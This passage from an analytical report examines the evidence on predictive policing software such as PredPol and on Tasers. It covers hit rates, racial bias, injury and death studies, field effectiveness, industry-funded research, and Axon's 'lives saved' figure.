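A study of a pilot this small could also have missed a real benefit. Suppose 3% of the 426 people, or about 13, would otherwise have been shot in a year. If the program had prevented half of those shootings, the difference of six or seven victims could still have been due to chance, and it would have been too small to notice in citywide totals. The study is decent evidence that the pilot had no large effect on the people on the list, but weak evidence against a smaller one.

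### A hit rate without a base rate

The best-known criticism of PredPol's accuracy is The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), which examined 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. Each prediction covered one type of crime in one box during a shift of just over 11 hours. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a crime reported to the police. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries.

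Patrols did not make the forecasts wrong by deterring crime. The reporters excluded the 129 predictions whose boxes police had visited, and Plainfield officials said that even those visits were coincidences because they had never used the software to direct patrols. But the company's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes and added, "I love our successes." A Plainfield captain told The Markup that he didn't know how the sergeant had reached that conclusion.

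A hit rate of 0.5% means little without knowing how often a random box would have been right. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 670 boxes. If one crime of the predicted type happened somewhere in the city during every shift, a random box would be right about 0.15% of the time, and the software was right nearly three times as often. With fewer crimes, a random box would be right less often.

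The software's highest possible accuracy was also low, because it made about 80 predictions a day and people never reported more than 22 crimes in total on any day. On a day with four crimes of the predicted types, even a perfect forecaster who had to make 80 predictions would get at least 70 of them wrong.

In the Los Angeles trial, the algorithm marked 40 boxes a day in Southwest Division, or 4,680 over the 117 days when officers patrolled the analyst's boxes instead. The algorithm's boxes contained 46 crimes, about one per 100 boxes, compared with about 0.4 per 100 for the analyst's boxes and an expected 0.2 for random ones. By The Markup's measure, the algorithm was wrong 99% of the time, even though it easily outperformed the analyst. Its task was also easier than in Plainfield, because any burglary, car theft or theft from a car counted as a hit.

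The Markup's headline therefore overstates the evidence. The software may have been much better than chance, and its true hit rate was probably higher than the recorded one, because fewer than half of crimes are reported to the police. But an officer who spent each shift in one of these boxes would wait, on average, more than 230 shifts for a reported crime of the predicted type, so a police chief should not buy such software expecting officers to catch burglars in the act.

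Comparing the software with a map of past crimes would be a harder test than comparing it with a random box, but The Markup doesn't report how such a map would have done. According to its data repository, it published its code, the predictions and the crime reports, so someone could run the test. They could count the crimes in each box during the first half of the period, mark the boxes with the most, and check whether those boxes predicted crimes in the second half as well as the software did. If they did, the city would have had no reason to pay $20,500 for its first year of forecasts.

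This analysis covers Plainfield because, of the 38 departments The Markup asked for data on where officers had patrolled, only Plainfield provided more than one day's worth. Without such data, nobody can tell whether a box had little crime because the forecast was wrong or because an officer was parked there. For an earlier investigation, The Markup had filed more than 100 public records requests about arrests, stops and use of force, and only 11 of the 38 departments provided any of the data it needed.

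The Markup also asked the other 37 departments whether they could name an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction, and none could. But the company promised to deter crime, and a burglar who goes home after seeing a patrol car isn't arrested, so the lack of arrests is weaker evidence against the company than it seems.

### Bias

Forecasts can follow racial lines even when the data leaves out race, because people of different races often live in different neighborhoods. In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo analyzed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 cities and counties, taken from a server the company had left unprotected. In 20 of the 38 places, most white residents lived in areas that the software marked less often than the median area, or never. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and of Latino residents in seven. In 27 places, the most heavily marked areas had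 more than their share of low-income households.

This shows where the predictions fell, but not whether too many fell there. If people in a poor neighborhood suffer twice as many burglaries as people elsewhere, an accurate forecast will mark their streets more often, and residents there may want the patrols. The company's chief executive made this argument to The Markup, saying a more even spread of predictions would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods."

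Deciding between these views requires a measure of crime that doesn't depend on police records. For drug crimes, Kristian Lum and William Isaac used surveys in a 2016 study. According to the surveys, people of all races use drugs at similar rates. But when the researchers ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, they found it would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighborhoods. Police record drug crimes mostly where they look for them, so patrols in a neighborhood can produce records that lead the algorithm to send more patrols there.

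Burglary and car theft, the crimes in the Los Angeles trial, are less prone to this problem because victims usually report them, though some groups report crimes more often than others. So the Oakland study shows what the algorithm can do with bad data, which is a reason to check the data a department gives it, but the study doesn't measure the bias in the forecasts that PredPol sold.

In a 2018 paper, PredPol's founders used Los Angeles data and found that people of color made up about the same share of arrests whether officers followed the algorithm or the analysts. This suggests that the software was no worse than the department's existing practice, which could itself be biased.

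The other paper, by a team led by one of the founders, is harder to reconcile with the company's advertising. The researchers estimated that if police in Indianapolis had used the algorithm, Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They found a way to reduce the gap. It made the algorithm less accurate, but they said its predictions might still be more accurate than human ones.

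The company did not adopt the change or send the study to its customers. The chief executive told The Markup that it was "an academic study conducted independently of PredPol." That is a poor reason to withhold the study from customers, because a founder led the research and its subject was the company's own method. A company may reasonably value accuracy over an even spread of patrols, but not while advertising that its software has eliminated the possibility of civil rights violations.

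The choice also depends on whether more accurate patrols prevent more crime, because otherwise giving up some accuracy would not leave victims less protected. The company never produced evidence that they do, and neither the Los Angeles trial nor any of the later studies showed it. The evidence of harm from the forecasts is incomplete as well. In the 11 departments that released arrest data, The Markup found that arrests in the marked areas were about as common on days with a prediction as on days without one. Some of these departments may have bought the forecasts and largely ignored them, as Plainfield did.

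### Police and lawmakers since PredPol

Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief*, a look back at the Philadelphia experiment, begins, "A few years ago, predictive policing was all the rage." Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking took on its engineers and customers but said it had not bought any of the company's crime prediction code. Before it closed, Geolitica had begun to sell cheaper packages without automated forecasts, and the police in San Ramon, California, chose the cheapest.

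European law now treats predictions about people more strictly than predictions about places. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. A list like Chicago's could therefore be legal or illegal, depending on what else the police knew about the people on it. The ban generally doesn't cover software like PredPol's, which rates city blocks.

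In August 2025 the British government announced plans for an interactive crime map of England and Wales by 2030, with initial funding of £4 million. The map is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services to forecast where crimes such as knife attacks will happen. Kent's police helped to test PredPol's algorithm more than a decade ago, and that test shows how the government could check the map's accuracy before any officer acts on it. To find out whether the map reduces crime, the government could randomly give some areas the new forecasts and others a plain map of the past year's crimes, using areas large enough to detect a difference in crime.

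## Tasers: injuries and deaths

A Taser acts directly on the body, whereas cameras, gunshot sensors and crime forecasts affect people only through what officers do with them. Any test of the claim that Tasers reduce harm therefore has to include the harm they cause as well as the harm they prevent.

A standard shock from a Taser's two barbed probes lasts five seconds, and the person usually falls as their muscles seize. An officer can also press the weapon against someone, a method known as drive-stun. Drive-stun causes pain but doesn't contract the muscles enough to disable anyone (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025, *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities*). When an officer fires the probes, the current can disturb the heart's rhythm or break down muscle, a probe can pierce an eye, and the fall can injure the head.

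Taser International originally sold the weapon as "non-lethal," under the slogan "Saving Lives Every Day." Company officials had not conceded that it had led to a single death, according to a 2005 report by the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California. The company has since adopted the now usual term "less-lethal," and its instructions have become more cautious. In 2009 it advised officers to aim at the back or abdomen instead of the chest where possible. The company said this would avoid a "remote potential risk of cardiac effect," but an internal memo gave defense against lawsuits as the main reason, according to the Associated Press investigation *In Hundreds of Deadly Police Encounters, Officers Broke Multiple Safety Guidelines* (Seewer, Dunklin and Stevens, 2024). By 2013 its training manual told officers to avoid prolonged and repeated shocks.

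Such warnings may help the company in court even if officers ignore them. Three officers in South Boston, Virginia, fired their Tasers a combined 20 times at a man who died. One of them said in the lawsuit that an officer who obeyed all eight pages of warnings would never use the weapon.

### Injuries in everyday use

The strongest evidence for Tasers concerns ordinary injuries. *Effect of Less-Lethal Weapons on Injuries in Police Use-of-Force Events* (MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith, 2009) analyzed 24,380 incidents in which officers from 12 departments used force between 1998 and 2007. After adjusting for other factors, it found that the odds of injury to the suspect were 65% lower when officers used a Taser or similar weapon, and 69% lower when they used pepper spray. Tasers made no difference to officers' injuries.

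A 65% fall in the odds of injury means a smaller fall in the risk. If half of suspects get hurt when police don't use a Taser, the odds are 1 to 1. Cutting them by 65% gives 0.35 to 1, which means 26% get hurt. The risk falls by about half, which is still a large benefit.

The benefit varied between departments. The National Institute of Justice's *Police Use of Force, Tasers and Other Less-Lethal Weapons* (2011), which summarizes the same research project, reports that the odds of injury with a Taser were almost 90% lower in Miami-Dade and about 50% lower in Seattle, but no lower in Richland County, South Carolina. It gives the reduction across all 12 departments as both 70% and almost 60%, so the finding that the odds fell is more reliable than the exact size of the reduction.

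The method may also make Tasers look safer than they are. According to Nielsen and colleagues, MacDonald and colleagues did not count probe wounds as injuries. Those wounds are usually trivial, but so are many of the scrapes and bruises that police record after a fistfight. Officers also choose the type of force to suit the situation, and might use a Taser on a man shouting from across the room but their hands on one who is already punching them. MacDonald and colleagues adjusted for how much suspects resisted, but police reports give only a rough idea of how dangerous someone was.

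Injury rates fell after police in Orlando and Austin adopted Tasers. In Orlando they fell by more than 50% for suspects and 60% for officers, and in Austin by 30% and 25%. Other changes in the two cities could account for some of the decline. A study published by the National Institute of Justice (2012) therefore compared departments that had adopted such weapons with similar departments that had not. Departments with the weapons did better on six of nine measures, including severe injuries to suspects. Because the departments chose whether to buy the weapons, the comparison isn't as good as a randomized trial, but it makes a general decline in injuries a less likely explanation for the lower rates.

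An injury rate can also fall because officers use force on more people. Suppose a police department fights 100 suspects a year and injures 50 of them. After getting Tasers, its officers injure only 30 of the 100 suspects they fight, but they also shock 100 people whom they would previously have persuaded to surrender, and injure 25 of them. The injury rate drops from 50% to 27.5%, while the number of people hurt rises from 50 to 55. The researchers on the federal project had some reason to worry about this. Officers who carried Tasers used them four to five times as often as pepper spray, and some officers and trainers hinted that colleagues used them too early.

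Nielsen and colleagues pooled 19 studies of real police encounters. The table gives the average share of people injured by each kind of force, weighted by the number of incidents.

| Type of force | All studies | Higher-quality studies |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray | 20.2% | 6.0% |
| Tasers and similar weapons | 24.5% | 26.8% |
| Baton | 30.4% | 40.7% |
| Physical force | 59.4% | 31.4% |
| Police dog | 43.4% | 95.7% |

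In the better studies, Tasers injured people only slightly less often than officers' hands did. One large study in the review, by Terrill and Paoline, found a higher risk of injury with Tasers than with physical force. Nielsen and colleagues call the evidence weak, partly because few studies made clear whether they counted probe wounds. Injury rates for Tasers in individual studies ranged from 0% to 75.6%, probably because of differences in what researchers counted and when officers used the weapon. The averages also count all injuries equally, from bruises to skull fractures.

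In *Safety and injury profile of conducted electrical weapons* (2009), Bozeman, Hauda and colleagues followed six police departments for three years. Physicians classified the severity of injuries to the 1,201 people on whom officers had used the weapons. Three people (0.25%, confidence interval 0.07% to 0.7%) had significant injuries. Two had head injuries from falls and one had severe muscle breakdown. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether other kinds of force would have done more damage, but it is good evidence that a Taser rarely causes serious injury in ordinary police work.

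Its headline figure is that 99.75% of people had mild injuries or none. That 99.75% must include two people who died in custody after police used the weapon on them, because neither was among the three with significant injuries.

Pepper spray seems to be less harmful than a Taser when either would work. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,348 incidents from 17 agencies and estimated that 13% of people would go to the hospital or die if officers always used a Taser, compared with 4% for pepper spray and 37% for police dogs. But only 26 of the 99 agencies approached supplied any data. The 13% is also so far above Bozeman's 0.25% that it probably includes many hospital visits for minor injuries.

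### What the death counts show

Reuters (2017) identified 1,005 people in the United States who died from 1983 to July 2017 after encounters in which police used a Taser. The reporters left out nearly everyone whom police had also shot, and any case in which they couldn't confirm Taser use. They obtained official rulings on the cause of 712 deaths, and 153 of these rulings (21%) listed the Taser as a cause or contributing factor. The Taser's manufacturer accepted responsibility for only 24 deaths, all from secondary injuries such as falls or fires.

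The Associated Press and its partners compiled a database of 1,036 deaths from 2012 to 2021 that followed police use of force other than gunfire. Stun guns were involved in 538. The 1,036 total can be mistaken for a count of Taser deaths, and it can't be added to the Reuters total because the periods overlap.

Neither count shows how many people the weapon killed, because many of those who died faced several dangers at once. Of the people in the AP database, police shocked 538 and held at least 740 facedown. Those figures add up to 242 more than the total, so at least 242 people were both shocked and held facedown. Many had also taken drugs or had heart disease. If a man on methamphetamine dies after two shocks and six minutes under an officer's knee, attributing his death to either the Taser or the drug assumes an answer to whether the shocks contributed.

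The death counts also can't show how risky Tasers are without the number of times police used them. The AP's 538 deaths are about 54 a year. If police shocked 100,000 people a year, about one in 1,900 died afterward, whatever the cause; if they shocked 500,000, about one in 9,300 did. To find the added risk, researchers would then have to subtract the deaths that would have happened if officers had used their hands or a gun instead.

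Seewer and colleagues found that in at least 180 of the 538 deaths, officers had fired more than three times or for more than 15 seconds in total. This fits the company's warning about repeated shocks. But people who keep struggling get more shocks, and they may already be in greater danger because of drugs or exhaustion. To judge the risk of repeated shocks, the reporters would also need to know how often people survive that many.

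Official rulings on cause of death are less useful as evidence than they should be, because Taser's manufacturer has tried to influence them. Weiss, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *Accident or Homicide* for the AP, report that the company sued an Ohio medical examiner who had partly blamed Tasers for three deaths. A judge ordered the examiner to remove the references to the weapon. Mark Kroll, a member of the company's board, urged police and prosecutors to "control the narrative" in a 2018 web presentation called "Managing Your Medical Examiner." He later told the AP that an examiner's opinion is not "infallible truth."

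Kroll is right about that, and the same applies to rulings that a Taser did not contribute to a death. Pressure from the company may have made Reuters' figure of 153 too low. The figure could also include deaths that a Taser did not contribute to, since an examiner may list the weapon as a contributing factor just because an officer used it shortly before the death.

### Sudden deaths after departments adopted Tasers

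Comparing death rates before and after police get the weapon is more informative. In *Relation of Taser (Electrical Stun Gun) Deployment*, Lee, Vittinghoff and colleagues (2009) asked California police and sheriff's departments about sudden deaths in custody, excluding shootings. Fifty departments had usable data. Their rate was 0.93 sudden deaths per 100,000 arrests before they adopted Tasers and 5.96 in the first full year afterward, a 6.4-fold increase (confidence interval 3.2 to 12.8). In the second to fifth years it was 1.44, not significantly different from the rate before adoption.

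These rates come from very few deaths. The departments in the survey made an average of about 2,900 arrests each in the year they adopted Tasers. At that level, the first-year rate works out to seven or eight deaths across all the departments, compared with about seven in the previous five years combined. The increase is still hard to attribute to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain. The paper reports a p-value of 0.006, which would normally correspond to a confidence interval from about 1.7 to 24, much wider than the published one.

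Separating out the first full year also makes a large difference. Combining all the years from adoption onward gives a death rate a little over twice the rate before adoption, with a rough interval from no change to a sixfold increase.

If each shock carried a fixed risk of death, deaths should have stayed high for as long as officers kept using Tasers. Lee and colleagues suggest that officers used the weapon too freely at first and then learned to be more careful. That is possible, but the study's most serious weakness is that the researchers did not check whether police had used a Taser on any of the people who died. They acknowledge that the weapon was probably involved in only some of the deaths.

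Among the 21 departments with data, the rate of fatal police shootings also roughly doubled in the year of adoption and stayed high the next year. Lee and colleagues suggest that Tasers escalated some confrontations until officers needed their guns. But a rise in violent encounters could have increased both kinds of death even if Tasers played no part. The departments adopted Tasers in different years, which makes a single statewide cause less likely, but the study had no comparison group of departments without Tasers, so it couldn't rule out local causes.

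Lee had also given expert testimony in two legal cases against Taser, according to a news report reposted by the campaign site Truth Not Tasers (2009). Readers should know this, though it doesn't make the findings wrong, just as owning PredPol stock didn't make its researchers' accuracy figures wrong.

### What a study with no deaths can rule out

Much of the research that found Tasers safe used healthy volunteers. Researchers shocked them, often in the back, and checked their heart rhythm, breathing and blood. They generally found no dangerous changes, and nobody died, but these results are only partly reassuring.

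By the rule of three, a trial with no deaths among n people is reasonably compatible with a true death rate of up to about 3/n. If each person has a probability p of dying, the probability that all n survive is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

If none of 30 volunteers die, the true death rate could still be as high as 10%. *Funding source and author affiliation in TASER research* (Azadani, Tseng and colleagues, 2011) found that studies with links to the company had an average of 129 subjects. With no deaths in a study of that size, the rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Nobody believes Tasers are that deadly. At that rate, about 28 of the 1,201 people in Bozeman's study would have died.

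Testing more volunteers would lower the limit, but only for people like the volunteers. The people police shock are often drunk, drugged, ill or exhausted from fighting, and officers may then kneel on them. Tests on healthy volunteers, however many, cannot show what happens to someone with a diseased heart who has taken cocaine. *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure* (Kunz, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested the newest model, the Taser 10, on volunteers. Such a study can answer questions about wounds, but it cannot establish the risk of death for people unlike its volunteers.

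Bozeman's 1,201 cases are more useful because they were real arrests, but applying the rule depends on how we classify the two deaths. Nielsen and colleagues report that both people had struggled intensely with police and collapsed 20 minutes and 5 minutes after the shock. The first had an enlarged, weakened heart and cocaine in the blood, and the second had taken antipsychotic drugs. The medical examiners concluded that the weapon had neither caused nor contributed to either death. The delays make it unlikely that the current stopped the heart immediately, but they don't rule out that pain and exertion from the shocks contributed.

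If the examiners were right that the weapon caused neither death, the true death rate could still be as high as 3/1,201, or about one in 400. If they were wrong about both, the best estimate is one in 600 and the upper limit is about one in 190. Even the smaller of these two upper limits would allow 250 deaths for every 100,000 people shocked. Showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 field uses with no death attributable to the weapon. Bozeman's study supports the claim that serious injuries are uncommon, but it is too small to show that the weapon almost never kills.

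### Who paid for the research

Azadani and colleagues also examined whether company funding was associated with researchers' conclusions. They collected 50 studies of people or animals published up to September 2010. Two reviewers who didn't know the hypothesis judged whether each study concluded that Tasers were harmful, probably harmful, unlikely to be harmful or not harmful.

Of the 23 studies with company funding or an author with financial ties to the company, 22 (96%) fell into the last two groups, compared with 15 of the 27 other studies (56%). The figure of 22 other studies in the paper's abstract is a misprint. The odds of a favorable conclusion were 17.6 times as high for company-linked studies as for the others, with a confidence interval from 2.1 to 150.1. The interval is wide because only one company-linked study found probable harm. If two had, the ratio would have been 8.4.

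Azadani and colleagues say that company-linked studies were "nearly 18 times more likely" to find Tasers safe, but this confuses odds with probability. Company-linked studies were 1.7 times as likely as unlinked ones to do so (96% compared with 56%). Even among the unlinked studies, most found the weapon safe or probably safe.

One reply is that researchers with and without company links ran different kinds of study. Several company-funded experiments shocked healthy people in the back, far from the heart, while some experiments without company links put the current close to the hearts of anesthetized pigs. Pig hearts are more prone to dangerous rhythms than human hearts. Azadani and colleagues raise this possibility but do not adjust for it. They report 32 human studies and 18 animal studies without saying how many of each had company links.

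A rough calculation shows how much of the gap study type could explain. Suppose that funding made no difference, and that 4 of the company-linked studies and 14 of the others used animals. Suppose also that half of the animal studies and an eighth of the human studies found harm, which matches the 13 studies that actually did. We would then expect 81% of company-linked studies and 68% of the others to find Tasers safe, a gap of 13 percentage points, or about a third of the real one. Study type could explain the whole gap if company-linked researchers had done no animal studies and nearly all the findings of harm had come from animals. The reply is plausible, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

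Even if study type explains everything, funding may still matter, because a company that mainly pays for experiments on healthy volunteers will get many favorable results without anyone falsifying data. Each result may be correct, but a buyer who counts them will learn little about the people most at risk. Unfavorable studies may also have gone unpublished, as Azadani and colleagues point out.

The critics have interests as well. Azadani and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers not linked to the company may have testified against it, but say they couldn't determine which. Lee, a co-author, had testified in two such cases, and the paper declares no conflict of interest. Its 50 reviewed studies include Lee's study of sudden deaths.

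Later research hasn't filled the gap. *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* (Baliatsas, Gerbecks and colleagues, 2021) concluded that the evidence established neither that shocks directly harm vulnerable people nor that shocking them is safe. In 2011, the researchers on the federal project proposed comparing people who died after police used force on them with similar people who survived. The company's position would be much stronger if those who died had received no more shocks than survivors with the same drugs in their blood, illnesses and time under restraint. The company's own database of deaths in custody after Taser use could supply many of the cases, but the company declined to share the data with Reuters.

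## Tasers: how often they work and how many lives they save

A weapon that sometimes injures people can still be worth carrying if it ends fights and keeps officers from firing their guns. Axon has said that a Taser subdues people in the great majority of uses, and it says on its website that the weapon has saved more than 300,000 people from death or serious injury.

### How often a Taser works

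Company officials have at various times put Tasers' success rate in the field at 86%, 94% and 97%. In 2015 Rick Smith gave a range of 80% to 95%. Gilbert, Caputo and Hing (2019) compared these figures with police records in *Tasers are less reliable than their maker has claimed*, an investigation for the public radio newsroom APM Reports. They asked police in the 20 largest American cities for data and got usable records from 12, covering more than 30,000 uses. The table gives the share of uses that each department recorded as effective.

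| City | Effective uses |
|---|---|
| El Paso | 79.5% |
| New York | 77.4% |
| Columbus | 77.3% |
| Houston | 73.7% |
| Denver | 73.6% |
| Charlotte-Mecklenburg | 69.7% |
| Dallas | 68.0% |
| Atlanta | 67.8% |
| Fort Worth | 62.4% |
| Seattle | 60.6% |
| Los Angeles | 57.1% |
| Indianapolis | 54.7% |

El Paso just about reaches the bottom of Smith's range, and no other city does. But the departments count uses differently. If an officer fires three times and only the third shock works, Los Angeles records one success in three uses, while New York records one success in one use.

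This difference accounts for much of the low figure in Los Angeles. According to the Los Angeles Times (2016), officers there pulled the trigger 1,101 times in 519 incidents in 2015, and 53% of those pulls worked. That is about 584 successful pulls, or more than one per incident. A Taser may therefore have worked eventually in nearly every incident, or several times in some and never in others. New York's more generous method gives only 77%, so counting rules can't explain the whole gap between the company's claims and the police records.

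The ratings are also subjective. A New York detective told Gothamist that they depend on each officer's interpretation (*Numbers Show NYPD Tasers Are Less Effective*, 2019). With the newer Taser, New York officers rated 71.9% of uses effective, yet people kept resisting or attacking after 36%. These figures add up to 108%, so if they cover the same uses, officers must have rated at least 8% of uses effective even though the person kept resisting or attacking.

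Axon replied that police databases are unreliable and that most leave out people who give up when an officer just draws the weapon. Axon's *How safe are TASER weapons?* cites a British study in which officers fired only 18% of the Tasers they drew. At that rate, 82 of every 100 draws end without a shot. If all 82 count as successes and the weapon works in 60% of the other 18, the success rate is 93%, close to what the company claims.

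The 93% figure would count people who would have surrendered anyway as Taser successes. It would also mislead an officer who needs to know whether firing will stop a man with a knife. It is still reasonable to measure what happens when officers draw a Taser. Fort Worth and Seattle record these displays, and including them barely changed the success rate, according to WCBE's *Despite Widespread Use, Police Rate Tasers As Less Effective Than Believed* (2019).

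Axon can point to one study of a large police agency in which Tasers worked 90.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for pepper spray. Some departments may well get the results the company advertised, but the records from the 12 cities suggest that most big departments don't.

### The newer models

Starting in 2009, Axon introduced models with roughly half the electrical charge of the popular X26, saying they would be safer for suspects. *Taser maker settles lawsuit with cop who claimed the weapon was underpowered* (Gilbert, 2019) reported that Houston's success rate fell from 75% to 69% when its police switched to the newer models. New York's fell from 78% to 71.9%. LAist reported that the newer model worked in 54% of uses in Los Angeles, which was 6 or 7 percentage points below the older one.

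These comparisons are more reliable than comparisons between cities, because each department used the same definition for both models. The reporters adjusted for other factors, such as the officer's rank and repeated shocks in one incident (Hing, 2019, *How we did it*). They left out Fort Worth because police there had added a "limited" category of effectiveness at about the time the department changed models. The newer models also had a lower success rate in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, but the difference was statistically significant only in the other three cities.

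The evidence does not prove that the weapon got worse. In 2015 Los Angeles ordered nearly every patrol officer to carry the new model, so less practiced officers may have been firing it. Officers also knew which model they had, and a rumor that the new one was weaker could have led them to rate it lower.

Axon has weaker evidence that the new models work equally well. Gilbert and colleagues found only one publicly available study that supported this claim. In that study, the company's medical director gave four volunteers two shocks each and watched whether they could complete an attack with a rubber knife. Even if all eight shocks had stopped the attack, the true failure rate could have been as high as 31%. The director's other comparisons brought the total to about 150 people. A field study would need about 870 uses of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in effectiveness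 from 75% to 69%.

Distance may matter as much as charge. A Taser's two darts must land at least 12 inches apart to lock up enough muscle. The darts separate as they fly, so most older models had to be fired from at least about 7 feet away, and the newer X2 from about 9. Police in New York and Fort Worth fired from 7 feet or less about three-quarters of the time. At 3 feet, an X2's darts would land only about 4 inches apart. The X2's narrower spread could have contributed to the fall in effectiveness in Houston, which used that model. Dart spread can't explain the falls in New York and Los Angeles, because the X26P they adopted spreads its darts at the same angle as the older X26.

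Axon said nothing was wrong with these models, but the Taser 7, released in 2018, reaches the 12-inch spread at about 4 feet. For its successor, the Taser 10, Smith offered investors customers' accounts and a video. The video, played on a February 2026 earnings call, showed police in Scottsdale, Arizona, using a Taser 10 to stop a woman with a knife who had asked officers to kill her (Axon, 2026). Smith said officers at the scene thought they would very likely have shot her if she had taken another step. The Taser may well have saved her life, but one success chosen by the company can't show how often the weapon works.

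### Shootings after a Taser failed

Gilbert and colleagues found 258 cases from 2015 to 2017 in which American police shot and killed someone after a Taser failed to subdue them, about one in 12 of all fatal police shootings. In 106 of the 258 cases, the person became more violent after the shock, which the reporters took as a sign that the Taser may have made things worse.

Taser failures may have contributed to some of these deaths, but the reporters selected the cases because they ended in a fatal shooting. Someone who was already becoming more violent might have continued to do so without the shock, and an officer without a Taser might have fired a gun sooner. The database could not include cases in which a Taser worked and nobody died. The 258 deaths show that failures can have serious consequences, but they don't show whether police would have killed more or fewer people without Tasers.

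One of the 258 was Phil Grenon, a 76-year-old man with mental illness who confronted police in Burlington, Vermont, with a knife in each hand. After a standoff of almost four hours, officers found him in his shower, still holding the knives. They planned to stun him and pin him to the wall with a shield. Grenon pulled out the darts and came at them with the knives, a second officer's Taser also failed, and a third officer shot and killed him. The police chief later said that, knowing how often Tasers fail, the department would not make the same plan again. Grenon was alone and in no position to hurt anyone else, so officers could have kept waiting. A Taser can therefore lead to a death without injuring anyone itself, if officers rely on it to end a situation they could have left alone.

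### Where the 300,000 lives come from

In an undated announcement, TASER International explained how it calculated the "Saves Counter" on its website. It multiplied the number of times police had used its weapons, about 1.4 million, by 5.4%, the share of uses in one study that had "clearly prevented use of lethal force by police." That gives about 76,000 saves. The figure in the headline was 77,777, presumably because the company used an unrounded number of uses.

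Axon's *Statistics* currently lists 5,618,407 field uses and more than 300,000 lives saved "from potential death or serious injury," figures that fit the same formula.

5,618,407 × 0.054 ≈ 303,400

The 5.4% comes from *Conductive electrical devices* (Eastman, Metzger and colleagues, 2008), which studied 426 consecutive uses by Dallas police over 15 months from November 2004, soon after they got the weapons. Since 5.4% of 426 is 23, the claim of 300,000 lives saved is based on 23 incidents in one city two decades ago, each of which adds about 13,200 lives to the total.

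Chance alone makes the total very uncertain. With 23 cases out of 426, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 3.6% to 8.0%, which puts the total between about 200,000 and 450,000. The range for the total also depends on two doubtful assumptions, that all 23 judgments were correct and that Dallas in 2005 was typical of everywhere since.

Nobody knows what would have happened in those 23 incidents without a Taser. Even an officer who sincerely believes that the alternative was a gun might have backed away, called for help or talked the person down. Axon's *Transforming Public Safety with Technology* defines lives saved as the number of times lethal force "was justified but not used" because of a Taser. But officers don't fire every time the law would allow it, and the people they fire at often survive. If officers would have fired in half of the cases, and half of the people they fired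 at would have died, the 300,000 falls to about 76,000.

The formula also applies Dallas's share to more than 80 countries, including Britain, where most officers don't carry guns and so couldn't have fired one instead of a Taser. The share could easily have changed over time, too. When officers start using Tasers on people who pose less danger, they use them more often without preventing more shootings, but the counter still adds 0.054 of a life saved for each extra use.

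Even the number of uses is an estimate. In its announcement, the company assumed that police use each device about once every two years. Los Angeles bought more than 3,100 Tasers in 2014 and 2015, and its officers used Tasers in 519 incidents in 2015. That is about one incident per device every six years, or one trigger pull every three years. This is only a rough check, because many of the devices arrived during those two years, but it suggests that the company's assumed rate is too high for at least one large department.

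National figures provide another check. The announcement said that police used Tasers more than 900 times a day, which by the formula would save about 17,700 people a year. Axon counted 1,142 civilians shot and killed by US police in 2022. If even half of the people supposedly saved were American, US police without Tasers would have used lethal force almost 9,000 more times a year, nearly eight times the number of people they shot and killed. This is hard to believe, even allowing for people who survive being shot.

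The total also does not subtract people killed by a Taser or people who died after a shock failed. Axon's *Statistics* page extrapolates from a small safety study in the same way, describing 5.6 million uses "at a 99.75% safety rate." The 99.75% comes from Bozeman and colleagues' study of 1,201 uses, as Axon's other page correctly states.

Tasers may still have saved many people. If the true share were a tenth of the Dallas figure, the formula would give about 30,000 lives saved. But the Dallas study can't distinguish between these totals. Researchers could check its result against the city's records, because preventing 23 uses of lethal force in 15 months should have reduced police shootings in Dallas by about 18 a year.

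### Studies with a comparison group

Axon cites two studies that come closer to testing whether Tasers replace guns. The first compared police agencies and, in Axon's summary, found that those with looser rules on Tasers had fewer fatal police shootings. It suggested that looser rules could reduce the use of firearms by two-thirds. But agencies write their own rules, and those with looser rules may differ in other ways, such as how much violent crime they face.

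The second study has a better design because it examines a change that police departments did not choose. In 2016, a federal appeals court limited Taser use in the states it covers to situations with an immediate safety risk. Afterward, those states had an estimated 2.90 more police shootings a month, while comparison states had 4.17 fewer. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore about 7 more shootings a month under the stricter rule.

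This is the best evidence for Axon's claim on its page, but more than half of the estimated effect comes from the fall in shootings in states where the law had not changed. Something else must have reduced shootings there, and it may not have affected the states under the ruling equally.

Other studies are less favorable. In the California study by Lee and colleagues, which had no comparison group, fatal police shootings rose after departments adopted Tasers. In 2010, Chicago police extended Tasers from sergeants and training officers to patrol officers. The economists Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger found that Taser use then rose sharply and at first mostly added to other kinds of force. After retraining, Tasers replaced more of that other force, but Ba and Grogger found no evidence that officers fired their guns less.

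Police shootings are rare enough in a single city that Ba and Grogger could have missed a moderate decline. They would have been less likely to miss the decline that Axon's formula predicts, which is 54 fewer uses of lethal force for every 1,000 additional Taser uses.

A randomized trial in the City of London, published by Barak Ariel and colleagues in 2019, found that officers used force more often on shifts when some of them visibly carried Tasers, even though they seldom fired them. The researchers suggested that the sight of a weapon can make an encounter more aggressive. Displaying a Taser may therefore provoke some people even if it persuades others to surrender, as Axon argues. Because most British officers don't carry guns, the trial couldn't show whether Tasers prevent police shootings.

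### The goal of halving gun deaths

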